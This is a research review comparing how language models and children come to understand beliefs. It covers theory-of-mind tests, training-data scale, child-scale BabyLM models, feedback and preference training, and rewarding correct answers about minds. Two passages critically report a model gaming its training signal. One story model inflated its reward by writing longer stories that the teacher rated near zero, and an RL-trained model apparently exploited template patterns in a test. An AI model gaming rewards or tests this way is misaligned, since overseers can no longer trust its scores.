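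In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) found that, across 48 open models, those that did better on theory of mind also tended to do better on pragmatics (correlation 0.68). Theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did. But more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so the researchers also examined the internal workings of 20 of the models.

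The researchers borrowed a method from brain research. They gave each model stories about mental states, such as false beliefs, and comparison stories without them. Some comparison stories were about outdated photographs or timetables, which are also wrong about the world but don't involve anyone's mind. The researchers then took the units (individual numbers among the activations) whose values differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of the total, and disabled them by setting them to zero.

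Scores fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, as one would expect if the two share mechanisms. But disabling an equal number of the least responsive units also lowered both scores. On the study's statistical scale, theory of mind fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in this comparison, and pragmatics fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more. Most of the drop thus seems to come from disabling any units at all, and only a small part from disabling these units in particular.

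It is also unclear whether these units are specific to reasoning about minds. Disabling them did not clearly lower general language scores, but the researchers could not show that it hurt pragmatics more than language. It also hurt entity tracking, which is keeping track of where objects are after a series of moves. Working out where David believes the wine is requires knowing where it was when he left, so the units may do this tracking, which is not itself about belief.

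### Shortcut or belief?

The balanced design of the 192 passages rules out the simplest shortcuts, such as always choosing the first location mentioned, but other shortcuts clearly affect the answers. The word "thinks" pushes answers towards the original location, and the familiar outline of a Sally and Anne story probably does too. Neither can explain why the 32B version of OLMo 2 answered differently when the character had seen the move, since the wording and outline were otherwise the same. The model had learned in pretraining that it matters whether the character saw the move.

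The model could still have learned a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". This rule gives the right answer for all 192 passages and for the stories with several containers, but it fails when someone learns that an object has moved without seeing it move. If Marta texts David that the wine is now in the fridge, he will look there, even though he last saw it in the garage.

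In one of the new stories from de Haan and colleagues, Jake can't see into a box labelled as shoes, but he believes a friend who has told him that it holds toys. A rule based only on what Jake has seen would predict that he expects shoes. Claude got full marks on all ten questions that did not involve transparent containers or objects in plain view. With its reasoning switched off, it lost marks on six of them, so its success there seems to depend on working through the steps.

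Someone who thinks a model relies on shortcuts can add a second rule for what people are told, and a third for what they can work out. The philosopher Marta Halina, writing about the same dispute over chimpanzees, argues that this defence eventually fails. If an animal responds in the same way to closed eyes, a turned head and a solid barrier, the simplest explanation is that it groups them together as cases of not seeing. Trott and colleagues recommend applying this standard to language models. To meet it for belief, a model would have to treat a text message, a glimpse in a mirror and an overheard remark alike whenever they leave David with the same belief about where his wine is.

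Claude's results are a modest step in that direction, but Claude has had a great deal of post-training. These studies have mostly tested base models on one kind of story, in which a character either watches an object move or doesn't. The models' answers show that text alone can teach a model to take account of whether the character saw the move. Researchers could use the same comparison of two probabilities to test whether text alone can also teach models to treat seeing, hearing and being told as routes to the same belief.

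## How does the amount of text change what a model learns?

Researchers can measure how much text a model needed to reach a given score by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved partway through training. The developers of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, an older series of open models, published their checkpoints.

Rivière and colleagues gave the 192 passages to checkpoints from both series. The Pythia models, which were trained on 299 billion tokens, stayed at chance throughout, even the one with 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. The 1B model improved little, while the 7B and 13B models improved more, mostly towards the end of the stage. A model seems to need both enough parameters and enough text before its answers depend on what a character knows.

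Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in design and in the text they trained on, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the effect of more text. The improvement within OLMo 2 is better evidence because its design and sources of text stayed the same. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, which tends to improve a model by itself, so some of the late gain may not come from the extra text.

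### Grammar long before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared when OLMo 2 learned grammar with when it began to do well on false belief tests. They tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

According to the paper's main text, OLMo 2 got more than 80% of the grammar pairs right after 0.05% of its training tokens and rose above chance on the false belief passages after 12.5%, which the paper describes as about 25 times longer. The 0.05% is probably a misprint for 0.5%, since 12.5 is 250 times 0.05 but 25 times 0.5. The appendix, which covers the 7B model, also points to 0.5%. It reports that grammar took under 25 billion tokens, and 25 billion is about 0.6% of the model's 3.9 trillion. The false belief score took at least 300 billion tokens to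 settle above chance.

The table converts these amounts to words, at two tokens per word, and compares them with the 34 million words that adults say to an average child by age five.

| OLMo 2 7B | Tokens | Words | Multiple of a five-year-old's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on grammar | 25 billion | 12.5 billion | 370 |
| False belief score settles above chance (appendix) | 300 billion or more | 150 billion or more | 4,400 or more |
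| False belief score above chance (main text, 12.5%) | 490 billion | 245 billion | 7,200 |
| End of the main stage | 3.9 trillion | 1.95 trillion | 57,000 |

The Pythia models were trained on almost exactly as much text as OLMo 2 7B had seen when it began to score consistently above chance, so the amount of text alone would roughly predict their failure.

The 7B model scored above chance, but it still got only about 57% of the passages right at the end of the main stage. Its grammar score stayed high once it had risen, but its false belief score went up and down as it trained on more text, and it got worse on stories in which the character really had a false belief.

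The 13B model did better, but its improvement depended on the wording. On the sensitivity measure from the previous section, a fixed habit scores 0 and a perfect model 100. Averaged over the checkpoints that Rivière and colleagues tested, many of them early ones, the 13B model scores about 8 when the story ends with the character going to get the object and 18 when it ends with what the character "thinks". In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for the end of the main stage, it scores 44 and 13. The two groups calculated word probabilities differently, so small differences mean little, but the contrast between the two wordings is large. With more text, the model's answers depended much more on what the character had seen when the story ended with the character going to get the object, but no more when it ended with "thinks". After "thinks", the model increasingly named the old location whatever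 the character had seen.

### Plain facts before beliefs

To work out where David thinks the wine is, a reader needs to know where it was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested whether OLMo 2 13B learned such facts first. They added a sentence to each passage for the model to complete, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the".

The model learned to give an object's first and last locations before it did well on false belief questions, and it remained better at the location questions. It also learned to name the character who had moved the object. This order fits the idea that reasoning about beliefs builds on keeping track of events. Similarly, most children who fail the false belief task still remember where the object was.

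But the model failed a question that should have been just as easy. When asked who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the character who moved it later. In the wine story, it would say that Marta had put the wine in the garage. It still tended to make this mistake when the questions were reworded to differ only in the location. A person who thought Marta had put the wine in the garage would have much less reason to expect David to look there. So the model's correct answers about David probably don't come from the reasoning a person would use.

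The researchers also asked about Marta's beliefs. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. When the passage ended "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13B model favoured the garage, the wine's old location. The researchers estimated that the word "thinks" multiplied the odds of this wrong answer by about nine. David's absence during the move multiplied them by about two and a half, although it doesn't affect what Marta knows. The model had apparently learned that the old location is a more likely answer when someone was absent, but it didn't reliably connect the absence to the right person.

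### Why finished models showed no effect of text

These results seem to conflict with a study of 41 finished models by Trott and colleagues, who found that a model's size predicted its accuracy but the amount of text it trained on did not. One explanation is that extra text may help large models more than small ones. Suppose it adds 10 percentage points to a large model's accuracy and nothing to a small model's. In a sample with three small models for every large one, the average effect would be 2.5 points, which is easy to miss. Rivière and colleagues tested directly for this interaction between size and text and found it.

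Finished models also cover a narrow range in the amount of text they trained on. Llama 3 trained on about three times as much text as OLMo 2 13B, while the checkpoints of a single model range from almost no text to trillions of tokens. If accuracy rises with each tenfold increase in text, a threefold difference will show little of the effect. Models from different families also differ in many other ways, so a difference in the quality of their text could easily hide the effect of its amount. The result for finished models is therefore weak evidence that the amount of text doesn't matter, but better evidence that developers can't count on more text alone to improve a small model's understanding of beliefs.

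### Children's word learning speeds up

To learn grammar to the standard above, a model needs hundreds of times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, so children must get more from each word. Frank's 2026 study suggests that children get even more from each word as they grow older, while language models don't.

He used checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. The data came from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, each with at least three checklists. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. The probability $P$ that child $i$ says word $j$ at age $t$, in months, is

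$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{18} + \log 365 - \delta_j$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how efficiently the child learns, $\delta_j$ is how hard the word is, and 365 is the number of waking hours in a month. The important term is $\kappa_i$, the growth exponent. If it is 1, the odds that the child says the word rise in proportion to age, as they would if the child learned the same amount from each hearing. If it is greater than 1, the child learns more from later hearings.

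The estimated exponents ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. If a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with an exponent of 1 and 70% with an exponent of 10.6.

For comparison, Frank trained small models with the fairly old GPT-2 design on transcripts of conversations with children. He used 18 amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words. An average child has heard about 24 million words by age three and a half, which is roughly when children get false belief questions right half the time. As the amount of text grew, the models gave checklist words higher probabilities in suitable places, but the growth exponents clustered around 1.

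Frank reached the same conclusion from the models' average error. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every word. The rest shrinks as the amount of text $D$ grows:

$$\text{avoidable error} = B\,D^{-0.32}$$

where $B$ is a constant. Since $2^{-0.32}$ is about 0.8, each doubling of the text removes about 20% of the avoidable error that remains. The share is the same for the first million words and the last. When Frank calculated a similar share for children, it rose as they grew.

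### What the exponents leave open

The formula uses age rather than the number of words heard. Between 18 and 24 months, a child hears more words, but their memory, attention and control of the tongue also improve. A language model has no counterpart to this physical development. Frank's possible causes of the acceleration include faster processing and learning how to learn, for instance by using known words to work out a new one. He thinks simpler input is an unlikely explanation, because parents don't usually match their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging a model's training text from easy to hard has not helped.

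A late start to learning wouldn't explain much either. If only words heard after eight months counted, a child's relevant experience would grow by a factor of 1.6 between 18 and 24 months, instead of 1.33, but the odds in the example grow by a factor of 21.

A more serious problem is that the checklists record only a yes or no for each word, while the measure for language models is a probability, which can rise in small steps. Suppose a child's familiarity with "spoon" grows steadily, and she starts to say the word once it passes a certain level. Her parents would mark "no" one month and "yes" the next, and the formula would turn this sudden change into a high exponent even though her learning had not sped up. Some of the difference between 1 and 10.6 may therefore come from comparing yes-or-no answers with probabilities.

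Frank also estimated how often children had heard each word by the time half of them could say it, and the number was much lower for words learned later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may repeat "ibex" after a single trip to the zoo. This fits with the idea that word learning accelerates, but the words on a checklist for toddlers are a selected sample. A rare word is likely to be included only if toddlers can learn it from few examples.

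Frank acknowledges that his evidence comes from fitting curves rather than from an experiment, and that parents' reports partly reflect how well a child can speak. Tests of how well children understand each word would help.

The finding about models also applies mainly to the kind of training he used. A large modern chatbot can use a new word correctly after one explanation in a conversation. Frank notes that models usually gain this ability only after training on far more text than a child receives, so a model may become a fast learner, but only after a much slower start than a child's.

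### Training on one family's speech

If models learn slowly from text, choosing that text more carefully might help. Researchers have trained child-scale models on recordings of individual families to see whether what children hear is especially easy to learn from.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained GPT-2 models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore head-mounted cameras. On a grammar test with simple vocabulary and two choices per item, where guessing would score 50%, models trained on a single family averaged 55% and a model trained on all 20 families scored 67%. EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge that includes items about social situations, asks which of two continuations is more plausible. On this test, the single-family average and the 20-family model's score were both 50%. A model that scores at chance overall can't have done much better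 than chance on the social items unless it did worse than chance on others.

These models were trained on far less language than a child hears. The 20 families provided 2.8 million tokens, about as much as an average child hears in two and a half months. The largest family provided about three weeks' worth. A score of 50% after so little text doesn't show that family conversation is poor material for learning about the social world.

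Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million tokens of adult-child conversations written by GPT-4, and these models improved on all four tests, including EWoK. But GPT-4 had trained on a large part of the web, and its dialogues may spell out facts about everyday life that real parents leave unsaid, so the small models were partly learning from GPT-4's much larger training data.

The researchers also tested whether the same words were difficult for the models and the children. They report in their abstract that a model's word probabilities correlate with the age at which children learn the words. In their results, however, none of the models predicted this age better than a count of how often each word occurred.

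In Feng and Frank's later study, GPT-2 models predicted speech from their own child's home better than speech from other homes. The researchers repeated the comparison with a program that looks only at the previous four words and uses counts of which word usually comes next. Its scores followed a similar pattern, correlating at 0.91 with those of the GPT-2 models across pairs of different children. On ordinary prediction, GPT-2 overtook the counting program only after training on between 400,000 and 1.6 million words.

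A program that looks back only four words can't solve the wine story, because the sentence that mentions David's absence comes much earlier. The GPT-2 models can look back further. But if counting short phrases predicts text almost as well as using distant information, training does little to teach them to use that information.

Feng and Frank also held the amount of text at 100,000 words and varied how many children it came from. Mixing speech from 18 homes instead of one improved predictions for the whole group of homes by about 0.36 bits per word, but had no clear effect on grammar. A wider range of families teaches a model more words and topics, while the rules of English are much the same in every home.

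### Speech to children or web text?

Child-directed speech might still be better than other text if a model gets the same amount of each. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) trained one model on 10 million words of adults' speech to children and another on 10 million words of educational web pages. They ran the usual test of which grammatical sentences the models preferred, but also had the models finish sentences. Another language model judged whether each completed sentence was acceptable English.

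| Test | Trained on speech to children | Trained on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP grammar pairs | 63.7% | 68.0% |
| Agreement between words, such as subject and verb | 58.6% | 91.0% |
| Finishing sentences that children begin | 92.8% | 44.1% |
| Finishing sentences that web pages begin | 44.1% | 21.1% |

The model trained on web pages was better than the model trained on speech to children at recognising correct grammar, but much worse at producing it, even when the sentence began like a web page. After a tenth of the training, the model trained on speech to children completed "I like to play with my" with "toys", while the model trained on web pages completed it with "be a few of the world".

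Short sentences are part of the reason, since they offer fewer chances to make a mistake. A third model, trained only on web sentences of up to six words, finished 59.9% of the children's sentences acceptably. That is better than 44.1% but well below 92.8%, so length explains only some of the advantage. Repeated patterns probably matter too. Adults often say "Do you want" and "That's a" to children, which gives a learner a few reliable openings and many examples of what can follow them.

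The result weakens the claim that speech to children is poor training material, a claim based mostly on tests of recognition. It doesn't show what models learn about people's beliefs, because a sentence can be acceptable English and still be wrong about what someone thinks. In addition, the web text came from FineWeb-Edu, whose filter removes most writing about social life.

### How far child-scale models have come

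BabyLM is a yearly competition to build the best language model from a limited amount of text. Teams can choose the model's design, training text and training method. In the smaller English contest of 2026, a model may train on a text of up to 10 million words and process up to 100 million words in total, counting repeats. The larger contest allows ten times as much of each. The limit on repeats makes the comparison with children fairer, since some earlier models went over the same text hundreds of times.

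*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI research system called Qiushi Engine ran the experiments and produced the model that led the smaller contest on 8 September 2026. The model's overall score of 42.25 averages nine measures on different scales, including how well a model's predictions match people's reading times, so it is not a percentage of correct answers.

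The leader and nine other high-scoring models got 67% to 73% of BLiMP's grammar pairs right. They scored 36% to 41% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%, and only 17% to 29% on entity tracking, which means following objects as they move.

Entity tracking is the closest of these to the wine story. OLMo 2 13B got better at answering questions about locations before it got better at questions about beliefs, and the leading models of this size still do badly with locations. They are better at grammar, which OLMo 2 also learned before locations.

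### A thousand days of recordings

These studies recorded families for only a small part of a child's life. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton University project that came much closer to recording all of it. Cameras and microphones ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes, for a median of 944 days, and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings of 17 infants.

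*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, *Science*, November 2026) trained a separate model for each of eight of these children, using the 6 million to 27 million words spoken around that child. The models started from sound instead of text, with no information about where one word ended and the next began. One part of each model sorted the sound into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a sequence became predictable enough, the model added it to a dictionary.

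Each model was trained on the speech in the order the child heard it, one day at a time. At the end of each day, it was trained again on some speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. The researchers based this repetition on the idea that the brain replays experiences during sleep.

*ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the first model, which had no replay, had learned no words by the equivalent of the child's second birthday. With replay, the models learned about 37 English speech sounds in around 15 simulated months, and then thousands of words. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, according to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026).

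This is good evidence that speech in an ordinary home is regular enough for a learner to find words in it. But the model learned words only in the sense that it recognised familiar sequences of sounds. It did not connect them to what they referred to, whereas a child who knows "spoon" on a parent's checklist can ask for one.

The sound was also cleaner than what the children heard. The researchers transcribed the recordings automatically and had a speech program read the transcripts aloud, which removed background noise and overlapping speech. It probably also made the sound of each word vary less from one use to the next. Learning from the original recordings would be harder.

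With identical settings, the models learned at nearly the same speed, while the children they were based on differed a lot. This suggests that the differences between the children come from more than how much speech they heard, at least in these simulations. The researchers then adjusted three settings to fit each child, which is partly why the models' vocabularies grew at much the same pace as the children's.

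### Adding what the child sees

To connect words with things, a model needs some information besides speech. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by a single child, with transcripts of what people said. The model learned to give similar internal codes to a picture and the words spoken at the same moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

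The words were few and named things a camera can see, but the result shows that matching sights with speech is enough to teach some meanings, even from a fraction of one child's experience. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) set out to repeat the work with all three children in the same video collection, using automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data.

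Neither project was designed to show that sight reduces the number of words a learner needs. Showing that would require training two models on the same speech, one with the video and one without, and testing their language without pictures. In the section of BabyLM's 2024 contest for models trained on text and images, no entry beat the organisers' own models. The images were mostly ordinary captioned pictures rather than a child's view of home.

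It would be harder to learn about beliefs this way than about balls. A camera can record that David was out of the room when the wine was moved, and later that he walked to the garage. To learn from this, the model would need to connect two events that may be an hour apart, but the method above only connects words and pictures that occur together.

### Could a child-scale model pass a false belief test?

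None of the studies above tested child-scale models on the 192 passages or any other false belief test that balances seen and unseen moves, and BabyLM's nine measures don't include such a test. These results therefore don't show whether a model can learn to track beliefs from as many words as a child hears.

A standard model would probably fail. The Pythia models were trained on about 4,400 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard, but still performed at chance. The best small models still have trouble tracking objects as they move from place to place. BabyLM's teams are looking for a new training method that could change this, but the improvement would have to be very large.

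A fair test would also need simpler stories. Speech to children may never mention keeping wine in a garage, and a model trained only on such speech could fail for that reason alone. Researchers could rewrite the passages using common words from the model's training text, then check, as psychologists do with children, that it can identify where the object was at the start and end. A failure would show a problem with tracking beliefs only if the model passed this check and still ignored what the character had seen.

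A pass would be much stronger evidence about children than OLMo 2 can provide. It would show that about 30 million words contain enough information for a learner to take account of what others know, even without a body or any conversations of its own. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be a lack of sight, conversation or some inherited advantage, or just a less effective way of learning from the same words.

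## What do models learn when they are given social exchange?

In pretraining, nobody responds to what a model predicts. Researchers have tried to supply these responses in several ways, and they tend to call all of them "interaction". Some train a model on transcripts of conversations. Others have a second model act as the conversation partner and reward what the first one writes. Companies collect people's judgements of a model's answers, or train it using its conversations with people. The table compares these methods with a child's conversations at home.

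| | Who responds to the learner? | To what? | How often? | Does the partner persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | Never | No partner |
| Simulated partner | Another model or a scoring program | Each reply or story | Up to hundreds of thousands of times | Yes, but it remembers nothing |
| Human judgements | A rater, then a model that imitates raters | One answer, next to an alternative | Usually once | No |
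| Conversations with users | Someone who wanted the answer | The latest answer | Two or three turns on average | Rarely |
| Child at home | Family and other children | Words, gestures and mistakes | All day | For years |

Training on transcripts isn't social exchange in the sense used so far, because nobody reacts to the model. The other kinds of training involve a reaction, but often a minimal one, such as a score or a choice between two answers.

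### Small models with simulated partners

Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, first trained a small model on transcripts alone, using 10 million words from CHILDES split into runs of three turns with the speakers labeled. They then gave it something a parent had said and two possible replies, the child's real one and a randomly chosen one of the same length. The model gave the real reply the higher probability 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a model trained on BabyLM's full and more varied collection. But the model trained on the full collection was far better at grammar, scoring 72.2% on BLiMP against the transcript model's 56.1%.

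The researchers then tried two ways of making the model better at conversation. First, they took 18,000 pairs like those in the test and trained the model to prefer the real reply to the random one. Its score on new pairs rose to 68.4%. When Llama, a larger model, wrote the good replies in the role of a child, the score rose only to 64.9%.

In the other kind of training, the model wrote its own replies to parents' remarks and received a reward for each. The researchers tried four rewards: word overlap with a reply written by Llama, similarity in meaning to that reply, a score from 0 to 5 given by another model, and the probability Llama assigned to the model's own reply. All four left the model slightly worse on the test, with scores between 60.6% and 63.7%.

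The training that helped therefore used fixed replies from other people's conversations, with no partner responding to the model, and the test took the same form. Training on reactions to the model's own words did not help, perhaps because the reactions were poor. Two of the rewards compared each reply with a single one from Llama, so a sensible answer could score badly just for being different. The training was also sometimes unstable, and the researchers did not search widely for better settings.

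A more natural reward would depend on whether the partner understood. Padovani and colleagues describe an experiment by Lennart Stöpler and four colleagues in which one model summarised a passage and another answered a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right. Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi instead rewarded a model for sentences unlikely to make a parent ask for clarification. Both rewards changed how the models wrote, and the second led to fewer ungrammatical sentences, but neither clearly improved scores on standard language tests.

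### A teacher that rewrites

In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) paired a small student model with a teacher that improved on the student's attempts. The "zone of proximal development" is psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The student had been trained on 100 million words and needed help with conversation. When the researchers asked what it liked to do in summer, it generated "What's the matter?" and, soon after, a statement that it was getting angry.

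In the first experiment, the student continued an extract from a telephone conversation, Llama wrote a better continuation, and the researchers trained the student to prefer Llama's version to its own. They repeated this for five rounds, each starting from the student's latest version. The student trained with the better of two methods scored 0.496 on a combined measure of how varied and connected its text was, against 0.425 for a model without this training. Human judges found its conversation grammatical and cohesive, but failed it on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

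In the second experiment, a different teacher made its language either harder or easier with each round. The students' scores were lower, between 0.386 and 0.469. Salhan and colleagues suggest that this teacher only demonstrated good replies, while the first also gave feedback on the students' own. Their description of the method doesn't support this, because the students trained on preferred and rejected replies in both experiments. The teachers were also different models. The results therefore can't show whether feedback teaches more than demonstrations.

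### A teacher that marks stories

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, rewarded whole stories. Their student model received the same fairy-tale opening every time and wrote what came next. Llama gave the story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward also included a bonus for length, up to a maximum of 100 tokens:

$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left(\frac{\text{teacher's points}}{9} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{length}}{100}\right)$$

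A further term discouraged the student from drifting too far from its pretrained version. Each student wrote about 331,000 stories.

The researchers started this training from checkpoints that had processed between 20 million and 900 million words. After the feedback, the model with 90 million words of pretraining wrote stories that scored higher than those of a model with 500 million words and no feedback. The researchers describe one million words of interaction as equivalent to an additional 410 million words of pretraining.

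That comparison makes the feedback look better than it was, for several reasons. The figure of one million words allows only about three words per story, one for each mark the teacher gave, and leaves out the roughly 20 million words the student wrote. The 410 million words were about four and a half more passes through the same 90 million words, not new text. The feedback stage took 20 hours of computing on one processor, while the full 900 million words of pretraining took less than 10 hours. Feedback took longer because the student had to write the stories. Only the teacher judged the improvement, and the student had been trained to raise that teacher's marks.

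The least trained model, which had 20 million words of pretraining, learned to increase its reward by writing longer stories, but the teacher still scored them close to zero. A full-length story gets 0.4 of a possible 1.4 points, or 29% of the maximum reward, even if the teacher gives it no points. According to Mayer Martins and colleagues, a model needs somewhere between 20 million and 50 million words of pretraining before it can benefit from the teacher's feedback.

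An average child would take about three to seven and a half years to hear that much. But adults' responses affect how babies babble in the first year, when the babies have heard perhaps five million words. The difference may be in how much the partner expects. Parents respond even to simple noises, while a teacher that gives every story a zero leaves a beginner with nothing to improve on.

### Which abilities improved?

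The table shows scores, in percent, before and after training on three of BabyLM's tests. The first two columns come from Padovani and colleagues.

| Test | Preferring real replies | Replies marked by a model | Teacher's rewrites | Stories marked by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 56.1 → 55.6 | 56.1 → 55.3 | 70.5 → 75.7 | Little change |
| Everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2 → 50.1 | 50.2 → 50.1 | 50.8 → 51.4 | Little change |
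| Following objects (entity tracking) | 30.7 → 32.7 | 30.7 → 36.0 | 24.1 → 26.7 | 30.3 → 33.1 |

The one large gain in grammar is hard to credit to the teacher. In the second experiment by Salhan and colleagues, the student scored 76.0% after one round with its teacher and 75.2% after five. If feedback were teaching it grammar, the score should have risen with more rounds. Either the first round produced the whole gain, or the students started out better than the model the researchers compared them with.

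Entity tracking scores rose in all four columns, but the test seems easy to do well on for the wrong reasons. Two of the student models that Salhan and colleagues trained scored about 41% on it, far above the others, but only 56% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. A model that can barely recognise a grammatical sentence is unlikely to be good at following objects through a text. Its answers more probably follow a pattern that happens to suit the test. A real improvement would be encouraging, since following objects seems to be a step towards following beliefs. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that coherent stories require a writer to keep track of characters and objects.

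None of these experiments included a false belief test, so we have to look at much larger models to see how feedback affects reasoning about minds.

### How preference training works

Post-training usually begins with examples. People or existing models write good answers to many requests, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. Next, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Asking a person about every answer would be slow, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters will choose. It gives each answer a score $r$, and its developers fit the scores so that

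$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen by the rater. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%.

The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. If this training runs to its ideal end point, the new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to

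$$p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The smaller it is, the more the reward matters. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the developers of OLMo 2 used, relies on the same relation but fits the language model straight to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Padovani and colleagues used it to teach their model to prefer children's real replies.

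A rater does respond to what the model wrote, but this is at best one turn of a conversation. The rater usually didn't need the answer, and the model receives a preference instead of a reply. It has no way to follow up on what was wrong with the rejected answer.

### Does post-training act like cooperation?

One turn might still be enough to teach a model something about taking another person's perspective, if post-training works like the pressure on people to cooperate in conversation, as *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The paper based this proposal on a comparison of 11 models with 73 children aged 7 to 10, using tests of false beliefs, lies, sarcasm and beliefs about other people's beliefs. Averaged over all the tests, none of the four base models matched the children. The models that did were all large and had instruction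 training.

But most of these models differed in much more than instruction training. Only Falcon, a small open model, and GPT-3 were tested both as a base model and in an instruction-trained version of the same size. Neither version of Falcon matched the children overall. On the simplest Sally and Anne stories, the base version of GPT-3 did better than the children, while the instruction-trained version did unusually badly. However, the researchers asked the instruction-trained version open questions and gave the base version sentences to complete.

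The format of a test can therefore hide what a model has learned, which may also explain part of the gap between PaLM and Flan-PaLM described earlier. Van Duijn and colleagues think that models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, and that instruction training teaches them to apply what they know.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing word probabilities on the 192 passages across base, instruction-trained and reasoning models. As before, the base models did worst on false belief stories without the word "thinks".

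Instruction training partly repaired this weakness. It raised the odds of a right answer about 1.4 times as much in these stories as in false belief stories with "thinks", though the plausible range runs from almost no difference to a factor of two. Reasoning training made the weakness worse, lowering the odds by a factor of about three relative to false belief stories with "thinks". It also reduced accuracy on true belief stories. Both kinds of training improved overall scores, but the reasoning models had become especially good at false belief stories that use the word "thinks".

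The researchers measured the probability of an immediate answer, with no reasoning first, so the result doesn't mean that reasoning models are worse at the task in normal use. It does suggest that rewarding a model for solving problems doesn't automatically improve its first reaction to a social situation.

Tests of OLMo 2 show which steps of post-training make a difference. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model improved markedly on false belief stories without the word "thinks", while its scores on stories with the word hardly changed. The misleading effect of "thinks" on true belief stories persisted through every stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that false belief scores improved, mostly in the smaller models, and mainly through training on example answers and DPO.

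If example answers account for much of the gain, cooperative pressure can't be the whole explanation. A model that learns from example answers is predicting text someone else wrote, and nobody rewards or punishes what it says. The examples might simply show the model that it should answer from the character's position.

If post-training taught models to consider what another person knows, their scores should also rise on true belief stories, where the character saw everything. Those scores mostly stayed about the same or fell. The 32B model got clearly worse on true beliefs while gaining little on false ones, so by the sensitivity measure used earlier, it became less sensitive to what the character had seen. The 13B model's gain is the best evidence for the proposal, because Rivière and colleagues found no matching drop in its true belief scores.

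### Rewarding right answers about beliefs

Developers can directly reward a model for correct answers to questions about minds, rather than hope that general feedback will improve its understanding of them. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 900 examples from each of three collections of questions about beliefs. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gave it one point for a correct answer and a tenth of a point for using the required format.

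The model became very good at what it had practised. In the table, "before" is the model's score before this training, when the researchers told it to reason step by step. Each of the first three rows shows a model trained on that row's collection alone, and the last two rows give the range over all seven combinations of training data.

| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) | 27.0% | 91.5% |
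| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 44.4% | 82.9% |
| ExploreToM (stories designed to be difficult) | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| OpenToM (never used in training) | 59.2% | 56.9–61.8% |
| FANToM conversations with a new kind of question | 43.0% | 40.9–45.9% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the model had to answer a new kind of question by listing which people knew a fact or could answer a question. If it had learned to work out who heard what in a conversation, it should have done much better on these questions than before training. But training on yes-or-no questions about the same kind of conversation made almost no difference.

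Results from Hi-ToM suggest that the model had instead learned to exploit patterns in the test's stories. The questions range from what one person thinks to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks. Before training, the model got 66% of the simplest questions right and 34% of the hardest. After training on the three easier levels, it got 73% of the simplest right and 94% of the hardest, which it had never practised. People find such questions harder as layers are added. A program generated the stories from templates, and some regularity in them probably reveals the answer more clearly at the higher levels.

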